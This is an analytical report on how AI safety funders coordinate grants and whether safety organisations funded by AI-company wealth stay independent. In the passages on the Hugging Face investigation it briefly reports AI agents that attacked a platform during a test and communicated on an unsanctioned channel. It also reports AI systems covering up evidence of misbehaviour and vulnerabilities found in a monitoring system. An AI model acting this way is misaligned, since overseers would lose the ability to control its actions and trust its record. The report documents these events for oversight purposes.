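| At least two must approve | 8% | 81% |
| A majority must approve | 1% | 50% |
| All five must approve | Almost never | 3% |

In this example, requiring a second funder's approval results in fewer harmful grants than a single funder would make, while far more good projects get funded. Requiring all five to agree blocks many more good projects, because the most pessimistic funder decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Funders could create such a veto by accident if a project could not start without money from all of them.

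Critics doubt that the curse does much harm in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support their principle. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would probably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid the curse, so it is not a flaw of collective action in general.

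The objection is persuasive for ordinary AI safety research, where a bad grant mostly wastes money and the funder can decline to renew it. But a second approval is worth the delay when a project could cause irreversible damage. Funders would need to apply the rule honestly, because a funder that disliked a group's politics could call its work dangerous to stop others from supporting it.

### Shared applications and notes

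A funder who receives a proposal that nobody else has backed needs to know whether other funders refused it or never looked at it. Suppose 90% of proposals are good and the other error rates stay the same. A proposal that no other funder has read then has a 90% chance of being good, but one that four independent funders have assessed and refused has a 46% chance. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers about this kind of adverse selection, but also says that many good opportunities are hard to spot.

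Funders who share notes can learn why a group still lacks money. Luke Muehlhauser, the Coefficient managing director who wrote the recruiting post, explained in a reply why this may happen even to groups that Coefficient likes. Some had found a use for more money only after their last grant, and Coefficient could not recheck every grantee every few months. Others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet its standard for returns. He also knew things about certain Tallinn grantees that made him doubt them. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell Tallinn's fund which explanation applied to each applicant, which would take little time and could prevent many mistaken guesses.

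A common application form also helps, because applicants write one proposal and every funder starts from the same facts. Funders can also share payment records. In its 2023 round, Tallinn's fund worked with another grantmaker, Lightspeed Grants. If Lightspeed recommended money for a group that had already received a quick advance from Tallinn's fund, the advance counted towards the award, so the group was not paid twice for the same need.

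Applicants may be less frank if they expect funders to share their answers with one another, and a false rumour about a project's founder could end all of its funding at once. Shared notes also go out of date. Muehlhauser suggested that people sometimes hear a group needs money when Coefficient has just approved a huge grant for it. The most damaging problem is that funders who read one another's verdicts may stop thinking for themselves. They can reduce that risk by sharing budgets and references early and keeping their opinions private until each has decided.

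### Co-funding and pooled funds

In co-funding, one funder leads the assessment and others contribute if they accept the result. Large foundations can do this even when their histories and interests differ. In October 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with a single open call for projects that use AI to improve cities' public services. The partnership is not about AI safety, but a similar call for model evaluation would spare applicants from approaching each foundation separately.

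The lead funder does most of the work, so every funder would rather follow than lead. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, with staff time in place of money. If the same funder always leads, the others also repeat its mistakes. Funders could divide the work by subject, with one leading on cybersecurity and another on alignment, as long as the others keep enough expertise in each subject to disagree with the leader.

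Pooled funds coordinate donors more closely, because donors hand over the money before anyone has chosen the grants and so don't argue about who pays for which project. Each donor might still be tempted to wait, hoping that others will fill the fund. A donor who dislikes a grant can usually do little except stop contributing. As with any shared adviser, several donors' money may end up following a single judgment about what to fund.

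### The S-process

Tallinn's fund uses a more unusual method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"), which combines several people's judgements without requiring them to agree. Each evaluator estimates how valuable each additional amount of money would be to each applicant, then revises these estimates after discussion with the others. The funder separately states how much to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulates how the money would be divided.

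A simplified example has three evaluators, each trusted with $100,000. The table shows how many points of value each assigns to the next $100,000.

| Grant | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first $100,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Laboratory, second $100,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Laboratory, third $100,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forecasting project, first $100,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

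A committee that followed the average would give all $300,000 to the laboratory. If the evaluators choose in turn, A funds the forecasting project, while B and C together give the laboratory $200,000. Stating the value of successive dollars matters because it lets B and C see that the laboratory's second $100,000 is worth less than its first.

In practice, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels often disagree. Its 2024 round had three panels, one general, one focused on fairness and one on freedom. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 organisations, 54 of which received money from only one panel. In 2025 the freedom panel recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superhuman AI, while the general panel recommended $46,000 and the fairness panel nothing. A panel can recommend nothing for a group simply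 because it preferred other applicants, so these figures overstate outright opposition. Even so, a single team would probably have turned down many of these groups.

The method is exposed to the unilateralist's curse for the same reason. Survival and Flourishing Fund says it tends to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. Evaluators can publicly disown a grant, but that does not block it. In 2024, two evaluators disowned a grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which still appeared on the final list with $119,000. Tallinn can change the amounts at the end, so he has the last chance to stop a project he thinks is dangerous.

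The fund adds a simulated evaluator whose values are the average of the other evaluators'. This simulated evaluator directed $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. It helps applicants that many evaluators like but none likes best. In 2024, three groups received money only through it.

Evaluators could also game the process. In the example, B might pretend not to value the laboratory, expecting C to fund it, and save the money for a personal favourite. If C did the same, the laboratory would get nothing, although everyone thought it was good.

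The S-process used to coordinate more than one funder. In early 2021, six evaluators served two funders, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement* (2021). A second round later that year had three funders. The 2024 and 2025 rounds served only Tallinn, as does the 2026 round. The new donors could revive the original arrangement, in which several funders share one set of assessments but trust different evaluators.

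Large funders would have to enlarge the Survival and Flourishing Fund a great deal to coordinate through it. Six evaluators on its 2026 general panel expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million, and Coefficient committed more than that every two days in August. To limit how many proposals the panels must read, the fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who first win a small "Speculation Grant", so whoever awards those grants can exclude a project before most evaluators see it.

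### Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation

The two organisations that most need to coordinate already compare notes on areas they both fund, such as AI resilience and medical research. Alexander Berger of Coefficient has not described any more formal arrangement, such as a joint application or an agreed division of costs.

The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic makes closer cooperation harder. Smith raised the hostility between the companies' chief executives and the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger rejected the label and said Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes in those disputes as the others involved. That is probably true of most of its staff, but its main donors invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's assets are mostly OpenAI shares. A group that tests both companies' models might reasonably object if Coefficient shared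 its private notes with a foundation whose board includes OpenAI's chief executive.

OpenAI itself has been willing to work with Coefficient's grantees. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in one grantee, Redwood Research, as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. The rivalry may even help applicants a little, because funders that distrust each other are less likely to copy each other's decisions, so an applicant rejected by one has a better chance with the other. Rival funders should find it easiest to share facts, such as which groups have already received money, and hardest to share opinions about the companies.

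### Whether money or people limits the field

Coordination helps little if the field cannot spend the money well. Absorptive capacity is how much more a field or organisation can spend in a year without a sharp fall in what each dollar achieves. Some charities can increase it by buying things. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, found that many recipients would need phones, so it raised money to buy more at about $15 each. AI safety's main shortage is experienced people, who take longer to find.

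Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If there are 50, the roughly $1.8 billion the field expects in 2026 comes to $36 million per person. At that rate, the field would need about 90 evaluators to handle $3.24 billion a year. 80,000 Hours concludes that even doubling 2026 funding would require dozens more grantmakers, and reports that several funders are worried about finding them.

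Coefficient's technical safety team offers some direct evidence. Its headcount roughly tripled while its yearly grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and Hazell judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the team had been leaving good projects unfunded for lack of staff. But grantmakers were judging their own choices, and most of those grants are too recent to have known results. Both Coefficient and 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient funds, also want more people to apply for grantmaking jobs.

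Scott Alexander, the writer and evaluator for Tallinn's fund who named five groups able to use another $10 million each, also said that the fund hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars using mostly common sense. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it does more harm than good, Tallinn's fund should stop.

Muehlhauser answered that the two funders do different work. Evaluators for Tallinn's fund respond to applications, whereas Coefficient's new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps in the field, designing organisations to fill them and recruiting founders, which takes far more time per dollar. Coefficient had closed one of its requests for proposals as it moved staff towards this work, so groups that would have applied lost a possible source of funding because Coefficient was short of staff.

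Both sides are partly right. Alexander's five groups would need $50 million in total, a twentieth of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026. Funders can give established organisations like these more money soon and with little investigation, so short-term evaluators could handle many of their renewals. Spending billions more each year would require new organisations, which experienced staff would have to help create.

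Funders may also be making the shortage worse by hiring too cautiously. Coefficient says it often hires fewer people than it plans to, and in May it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. Alexander had heard that it wanted six or more years of experience. Muehlhauser replied that general posts often suit recent graduates and named four who had succeeded, but another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Lowering hiring standards would add grantmakers quickly, but a bad grantmaker can waste tens of millions of dollars before anybody notices. Coefficient expects a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and possibly over $100 million.

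Funders can also spend more with the same staff by making larger grants. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, the new alignment organisation, exceeded the total that Coefficient's technical team had granted in 2025. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, the grant would pay for 64 researchers for five years. It shows that a funder can find a recipient for a very large sum, but Resolution then faces most of the difficulty, because it has to hire good researchers while other well-funded laboratories compete for them.

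## Whether safety organisations can take this money and stay independent

Many of the organisations that AI-company wealth could support also test the companies' models, criticise their conduct or campaign for laws to restrain them. An evaluator that finds a serious danger in an Anthropic model could delay the model's release and lower Anthropic's share price. If Anthropic's staff supply most of the evaluator's budget, publishing the finding could cost its donors money.

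An organisation is independent if it would reach and publish the same findings whoever funded it. Outsiders cannot see what it would have written with other donors, so they can only judge its independence indirectly, from who funds it, which gifts it refuses and whether it has published things its funders disliked.

### How money can affect findings

The most obvious method is a contract condition. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, with money from OpenAI. The contract barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, so some mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

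A funder who sets no conditions can still have influence, because an organisation that wants another grant next year has a reason not to give offence. The cost of speaking out is roughly:

expected loss = (chance the funder leaves) × (funder's share of the budget) × (budget) × (fraction nobody else replaces)

Suppose a group with a $10 million budget gets 80% of it from one funder and thinks criticism carries a 10% risk of losing that money. If nobody would replace it, the expected loss is $800,000, the cost of several researchers. If other funders would replace half, it falls to $400,000. The perceived risk can discourage criticism even if the funder never threatens anyone and the group is wrong about the risk.

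Donors can also change a field just by funding the groups they agree with. Suppose groups that work with AI companies have $10 million a year in total, and groups that want to restrain those companies have the same. New donors then add $30 million, $27 million of it for groups that work with companies. Those groups would have $37 million and the groups that favour restraint $13 million. The groups that favour restraint would have 30% more money than before, but their share of the total would have fallen from half to about a quarter. Politicians would hear much more from one side even if every organisation were completely honest.

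A charity that keeps donated shares has a more direct conflict of interest. If an evaluator held $20 million of Anthropic stock, an 8.5% fall, like the one on the stock's second day of trading, would cost it $1.7 million. Few recipients are likely to hold shares, since DAFs usually sell them and grant cash. But a group's future grants may still depend on the stock's price.

#### Access to companies

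Companies can influence an evaluator without giving it any money, because they control access to unreleased models and internal records. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, relied on such access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

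METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable aim, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR on the points that matter most, and they would have to even if METR's donor were neutral.

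### What the organisations will accept

METR has tightened its rules on donations as AI companies' staff have become richer. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once told potential donors in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter than that.

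METR now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", where frontier companies are those that build the most advanced models. The phrase "at the direction of" matters because Anthropic's staff will mostly give through donor-advised funds, where the charity that runs the account is legally the donor.

Refusing this money has not left METR short of funds. METR's *Updates* reports that the organisation secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute.

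The rule has gaps. It stops a junior Anthropic engineer from giving METR $1,000, but Jaan Tallinn, who owns billions of dollars of the company's stock, can give far more, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund is among METR's supporters. An employee could also give to a pooled fund that later supports METR, since the employee would not have directed that grant.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses corporate gifts from developers of frontier AI. In March 2026 it said it did "not currently" accept personal gifts from their employees either. Money with some connection to AI shares can still reach it through Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, and Longview Philanthropy. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* promises that funders neither choose nor review its stories and that it will disclose its links to them. However, Transformer added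 the disclosure about Longview to its article on Anthropic's donors only after publication.

Other groups openly take money from AI companies. Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. Its published funding list includes $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) compares evaluation with established industries where people expect to pay for such work. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation. These rules address conditional payments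 and staff's financial interests, but Apollo still has an incentive to keep the companies it evaluates as customers.

The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI developers' staff when Transformer checked in March 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they refuse such gifts.

### Anthropic's condition for its reviewers

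In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. The revised policy recommended that major AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims. According to Transformer, it also required those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

This clearly excludes a reviewer that owns Anthropic shares, but it is less clear whether it excludes a nonprofit whose donors own them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, was aware of the problem, since he remarked that staff could become major donors to potential reviewers.

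Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gave a fuller definition, under which an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A nonprofit that got 60% of its budget from Anthropic's staff could still meet this definition if it is read literally, since the nonprofit would own no shares and have no contract with the company.

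The 3:1 employee match makes it hard to argue that donations from Anthropic's staff are independent of the company. An early employee chooses the recipient, but Anthropic supplies three-quarters of the money. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing a limit on how much any organisation reviewing the company may receive from its staff, including the match.

Anthropic has named METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so it has more to lose commercially than METR does from a dispute with Anthropic.

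### Who paid for the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research were the two outside groups that analysed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a cybersecurity test. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

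| Support | Came from | Went to |
|---|---|---|
| Donations and government money | Many funders, none of them AI companies | METR |
| $36.6 million grant, November 2025 | Coefficient, mostly Good Ventures' money | Redwood |
| About $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models | Probably OpenAI | Both groups' researchers |
| Access to evidence about the agents | OpenAI | Both groups |

Perrigo (2026) gives the figure for the credits in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, and reports that the researchers themselves warned that using the credits could weaken the investigation. OpenAI probably paid for them, because METR says that AI companies give it free use of their models. The credits were worth only about 0.6% of what METR had raised in the previous six months.

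Relying on those models to examine the evidence was a more serious weakness. METR warned in October that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If a model missed or hid part of the record, it could mislead even investigators with fully independent funding.

Because Moskovitz and Tuna hold a stake in Anthropic, a sceptic might suspect that Redwood's grant made it too hard on OpenAI. Neither the grant nor the stake shows that Redwood was biased, but OpenAI's critics and supporters could each object to something about how the investigators were funded.

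OpenAI had more power over the investigators than any donor did, because it chose them and could have chosen others next time. It did not obviously punish them for their findings. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident in September. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee published several new vulnerabilities they had found in three weeks of attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. But OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had dropped its investigators after such a public failure. A small, embarrassing finding that nobody else knew about would be a harder test.

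### Claims that funding silences critics

Holly Elmore, for example, has accused Coefficient of turning down PauseAI US to serve Anthropic's interests. In his interview with Smith, Berger rejected the "Anthropic Foundation" label but did not address her case.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their relevant relationships and financial interests and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then ask for an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. The published summary does not cover shares owned by the donors whose grants the staff recommend, which is the conflict Elmore's accusation suggests.

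Her accusation would explain the refusal, but so would an ordinary disagreement about strategy. Elmore argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that it is wrong for any company to build superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and the public's consent, and that Anthropic does extra harm by making the attempt look responsible. A funder that hopes to make AI companies safer by working with them would probably turn down a campaign based on that argument, even if the funder had no connection with Anthropic. We cannot tell from the refusal alone which explanation is right, though Coefficient's private grant notes might show it.

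#### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders published the MisAnthropic Statement, which accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had signed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, claimed that other groups had privately supported the statement but feared for their funding.

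If Hendrycks is right, this would be the clearest example so far of AI-company wealth discouraging criticism. But groups in that position would not want to be named, so outsiders can hardly check his claim. He also has competing interests, since Coefficient used to fund his center and stopped, and he has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

Other groups may not have signed because they disagreed. Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that it wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, which would push its competitors to do the same. Many people in AI safety find that argument at least partly convincing. An evaluator that expects to assess Anthropic soon might also decline to sign so that it looks impartial.

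Elmore and Hendrycks think the money protects Anthropic from criticism. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, alleges instead that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn the public about AI. Both claims could be partly true if donors fund warnings about AI in general but avoid groups that criticise Anthropic specifically.

#### Funded groups that criticised Anthropic

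Several groups have criticised Anthropic despite taking money from people who own its shares. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has received grants from Tallinn's fund. The fund has also supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, even though the institute opposes building superhuman AI.

Coefficient did not treat criticism of Anthropic as a reason to end its support for Redwood. In May 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, publicly criticised Anthropic for weakening a security requirement shortly before the company had to meet it. Six months later Coefficient gave Redwood its large grant.

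Anthropic's leaders have also answered some criticism politely. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed nine complaints about the company, including its decision to drop commitments to slow down unilaterally if it could not show that its models were safe enough. In a long reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei disputed much of the list, admitted some mistakes, and wrote that the public benefits from people whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. This is weak evidence about grants, since there is no sign that Encode depended on Anthropic's donors, but it suggests that the company does not expect every critic to stay quiet.

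These examples disprove the strongest accusation, that nobody who takes such money can criticise Anthropic, but they don't show how many others kept quiet. The critics are also well known, which helps them raise money elsewhere. A new group with three staff and one funder is in a much weaker position. Most of the new wealth has yet to arrive, so the pressure to keep quiet could grow.

### What sponsorship does in other fields

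Medicine has the best measurements of how research findings differ by funding source. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical research, Lundh and colleagues examined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report results favourable to the product and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

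Careless methods do not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Companies can also get more favourable results without misconduct during the trial, for example by comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

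Tobacco research shows a far more extreme pattern. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) studied 106 review articles on passive smoking. Authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 31 of them, and 94% of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other 75. Some of this gap exists because tobacco companies looked for scientists who already doubted the danger.

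An Anthropic engineer who gives $50,000 to a safety group has much less control over the research than a drug company that designs the trial of its own product, so the gift probably has a smaller effect than the Cochrane figures suggest. But a drug trial usually has an agreed outcome, such as how many patients survived, while AI evaluators often have to use their judgement. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A small bias can decide the conclusion when evidence is that ambiguous.

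The evidence from AI research itself is much weaker. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those with identifiable funding had taken money from large technology companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared safety papers from AI companies and universities. It found that company researchers increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and paid less attention to problems after release, such as bias. These studies show that company money is common and that companies prefer certain topics, but they don't show that a grant changed anyone's findings.

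### Why more funders could make critics safer

New funders may help independence even if each is biased, as long as their biases differ. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that money from outside Coefficient grows from about $160 million in 2025 to roughly $790 million in 2026, so a group that loses a Coefficient grant has about five times as much other money to apply for. In the earlier calculation, that raises the fraction of a lost grant that other funders would replace, so a group risks less money by criticising its funder.

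Rivalry between the companies could help too. Donors who hold shares in one company have no financial reason to protect its rival, so a group that examines Anthropic could take money from OpenAI shareholders, or the reverse. The group would then face the suspicion that its funders wanted a damaging report, so readers would have to judge the report by its evidence. Rivalry would not help a group that wants to stop all the leading companies from training larger models, because shareholders in each of them would have a financial reason to oppose it.

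Defenders of staff donations also point out that employees' views can differ from their company's. OpenAI's staff gave heavily to a candidate whom the company's president wanted to defeat. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety in September 2026, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters the day the shares began trading, according to Nolan. Staff like these may be especially keen to pay for outside scrutiny.

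Hundreds of small donors are also less likely than one foundation to withdraw their money all at once. If 200 employees each gave an evaluator $50,000 a year and ten of them stopped giving because a report offended them, the evaluator would lose 5% of that income. But an unusually damaging report could upset most of the 200 at once, since they own the same stock and work in the same offices.

It may be better for donors to fund the work where their conflicts of interest do least harm. Anthropic's staff could pay for training programmes, biosecurity and basic research, and leave the funding of evaluations of their employer to governments and foundations without AI shares. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists four payments from Coefficient and Good Ventures in 2025 that total about $20 million. If Anthropic's donors took over costs of that size, Coefficient and Good Ventures could give the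 money they saved to groups that cannot accept gifts from AI companies' staff. Evaluators would then benefit from the new wealth without having to please its owners, although Good Ventures has its own, smaller link to Anthropic.

### Which safeguards work

The common safeguards protect against different kinds of influence:

| Safeguard | Conditions on grants | Fear of losing grants | Donors who favour like-minded groups | Recipient's stake in the stock |
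|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each source | Some protection | Strong only if donors act separately | None | None |
| Blind pool | Strong | Strong | Depends on who runs the pool | Strong if the pool sells shares |
| Sale of shares before granting | None | None | None | Strong |
| Disclosure | Exposes them | None | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Endowment | None when the gift is made | Strong afterwards | None | Strong if invested elsewhere |

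#### Caps

Suppose an evaluator limits each donor to 20% of its budget and has five donors, each with a 10% chance of leaving after a critical report. If they decide independently, the chance of losing more than half its budget is under 1%. If all five work at Anthropic and react the same way, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single donor. A cap should therefore apply to the combined donations of everyone whose wealth comes from one company. METR's old limit did count AI-company staff as a group, but it was just under 50%, and few organisations could absorb a loss that large.

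#### Blind pools

In a blind pool, donors do not choose the recipients, and recipients do not know whose money they have. The best evidence on a similar arrangement comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

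The experiment changed several rules at once, so the pool may explain only part of the result. Random assignment was probably important, and AI safety does not have it, since OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their own evaluators. Paying METR or Apollo from a pool would not help much if a company could choose a more lenient evaluator instead.

#### Selling the shares first

If a donor sells shares before making a grant, the recipient gets cash, so a later fall in the share price cannot reduce that grant. The next grant may still shrink unless the donor has also set aside cash for it.

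METR's founder, Barnes, faced a similar conflict over OpenAI shares. OpenAI would not let Barnes donate them, put them in a donor-advised fund or give them to another employee, and it allowed sales only occasionally. In September 2021, Barnes made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and later sold. The pledge reduced what Barnes personally stood to gain from OpenAI's success long before a sale was possible. Anthropic's founders have made no binding pledge of this kind.

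#### Disclosure

MATS publishes each donation with its date and amount, including $120,000 of free access to OpenAI's products in March 2026. Coefficient's largest payment to MATS in 2025, $11.8 million, came through the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that runs donor-advised funds (DAFs). If MATS had named only the trust, which was the legal donor, readers would not have known that Coefficient recommended the grant. Gifts from Anthropic's staff will often arrive the same way, so a useful disclosure has to include the adviser and the adviser's employer.

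Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and can make advice more biased. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers were paid more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Readers of a safety evaluation may have the same difficulty, because they cannot work out from a list of donors how far to adjust the findings.

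#### Endowments

An endowment gives an organisation enough invested money to live on the returns. A group with a $10 million budget that spends 5% of its endowment a year needs $200 million. Almost no safety group could have raised that in the past, but it is less than 0.2% of the Anthropic founders' pledge at the listing price. Once the group owns the money and has sold any AI shares in it, no donor can punish it for a report.

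The donor still decides which group to endow, so endowments could make a biased selection permanent. Endowments also protect an organisation whose work has become poor, because it no longer has to persuade anyone that it deserves support. A gift of about $100 million, enough for ten years, would avoid much of that problem. The evaluator could criticise its donor freely for most of the decade, but would eventually have to convince a new funder that its work was worth paying for.
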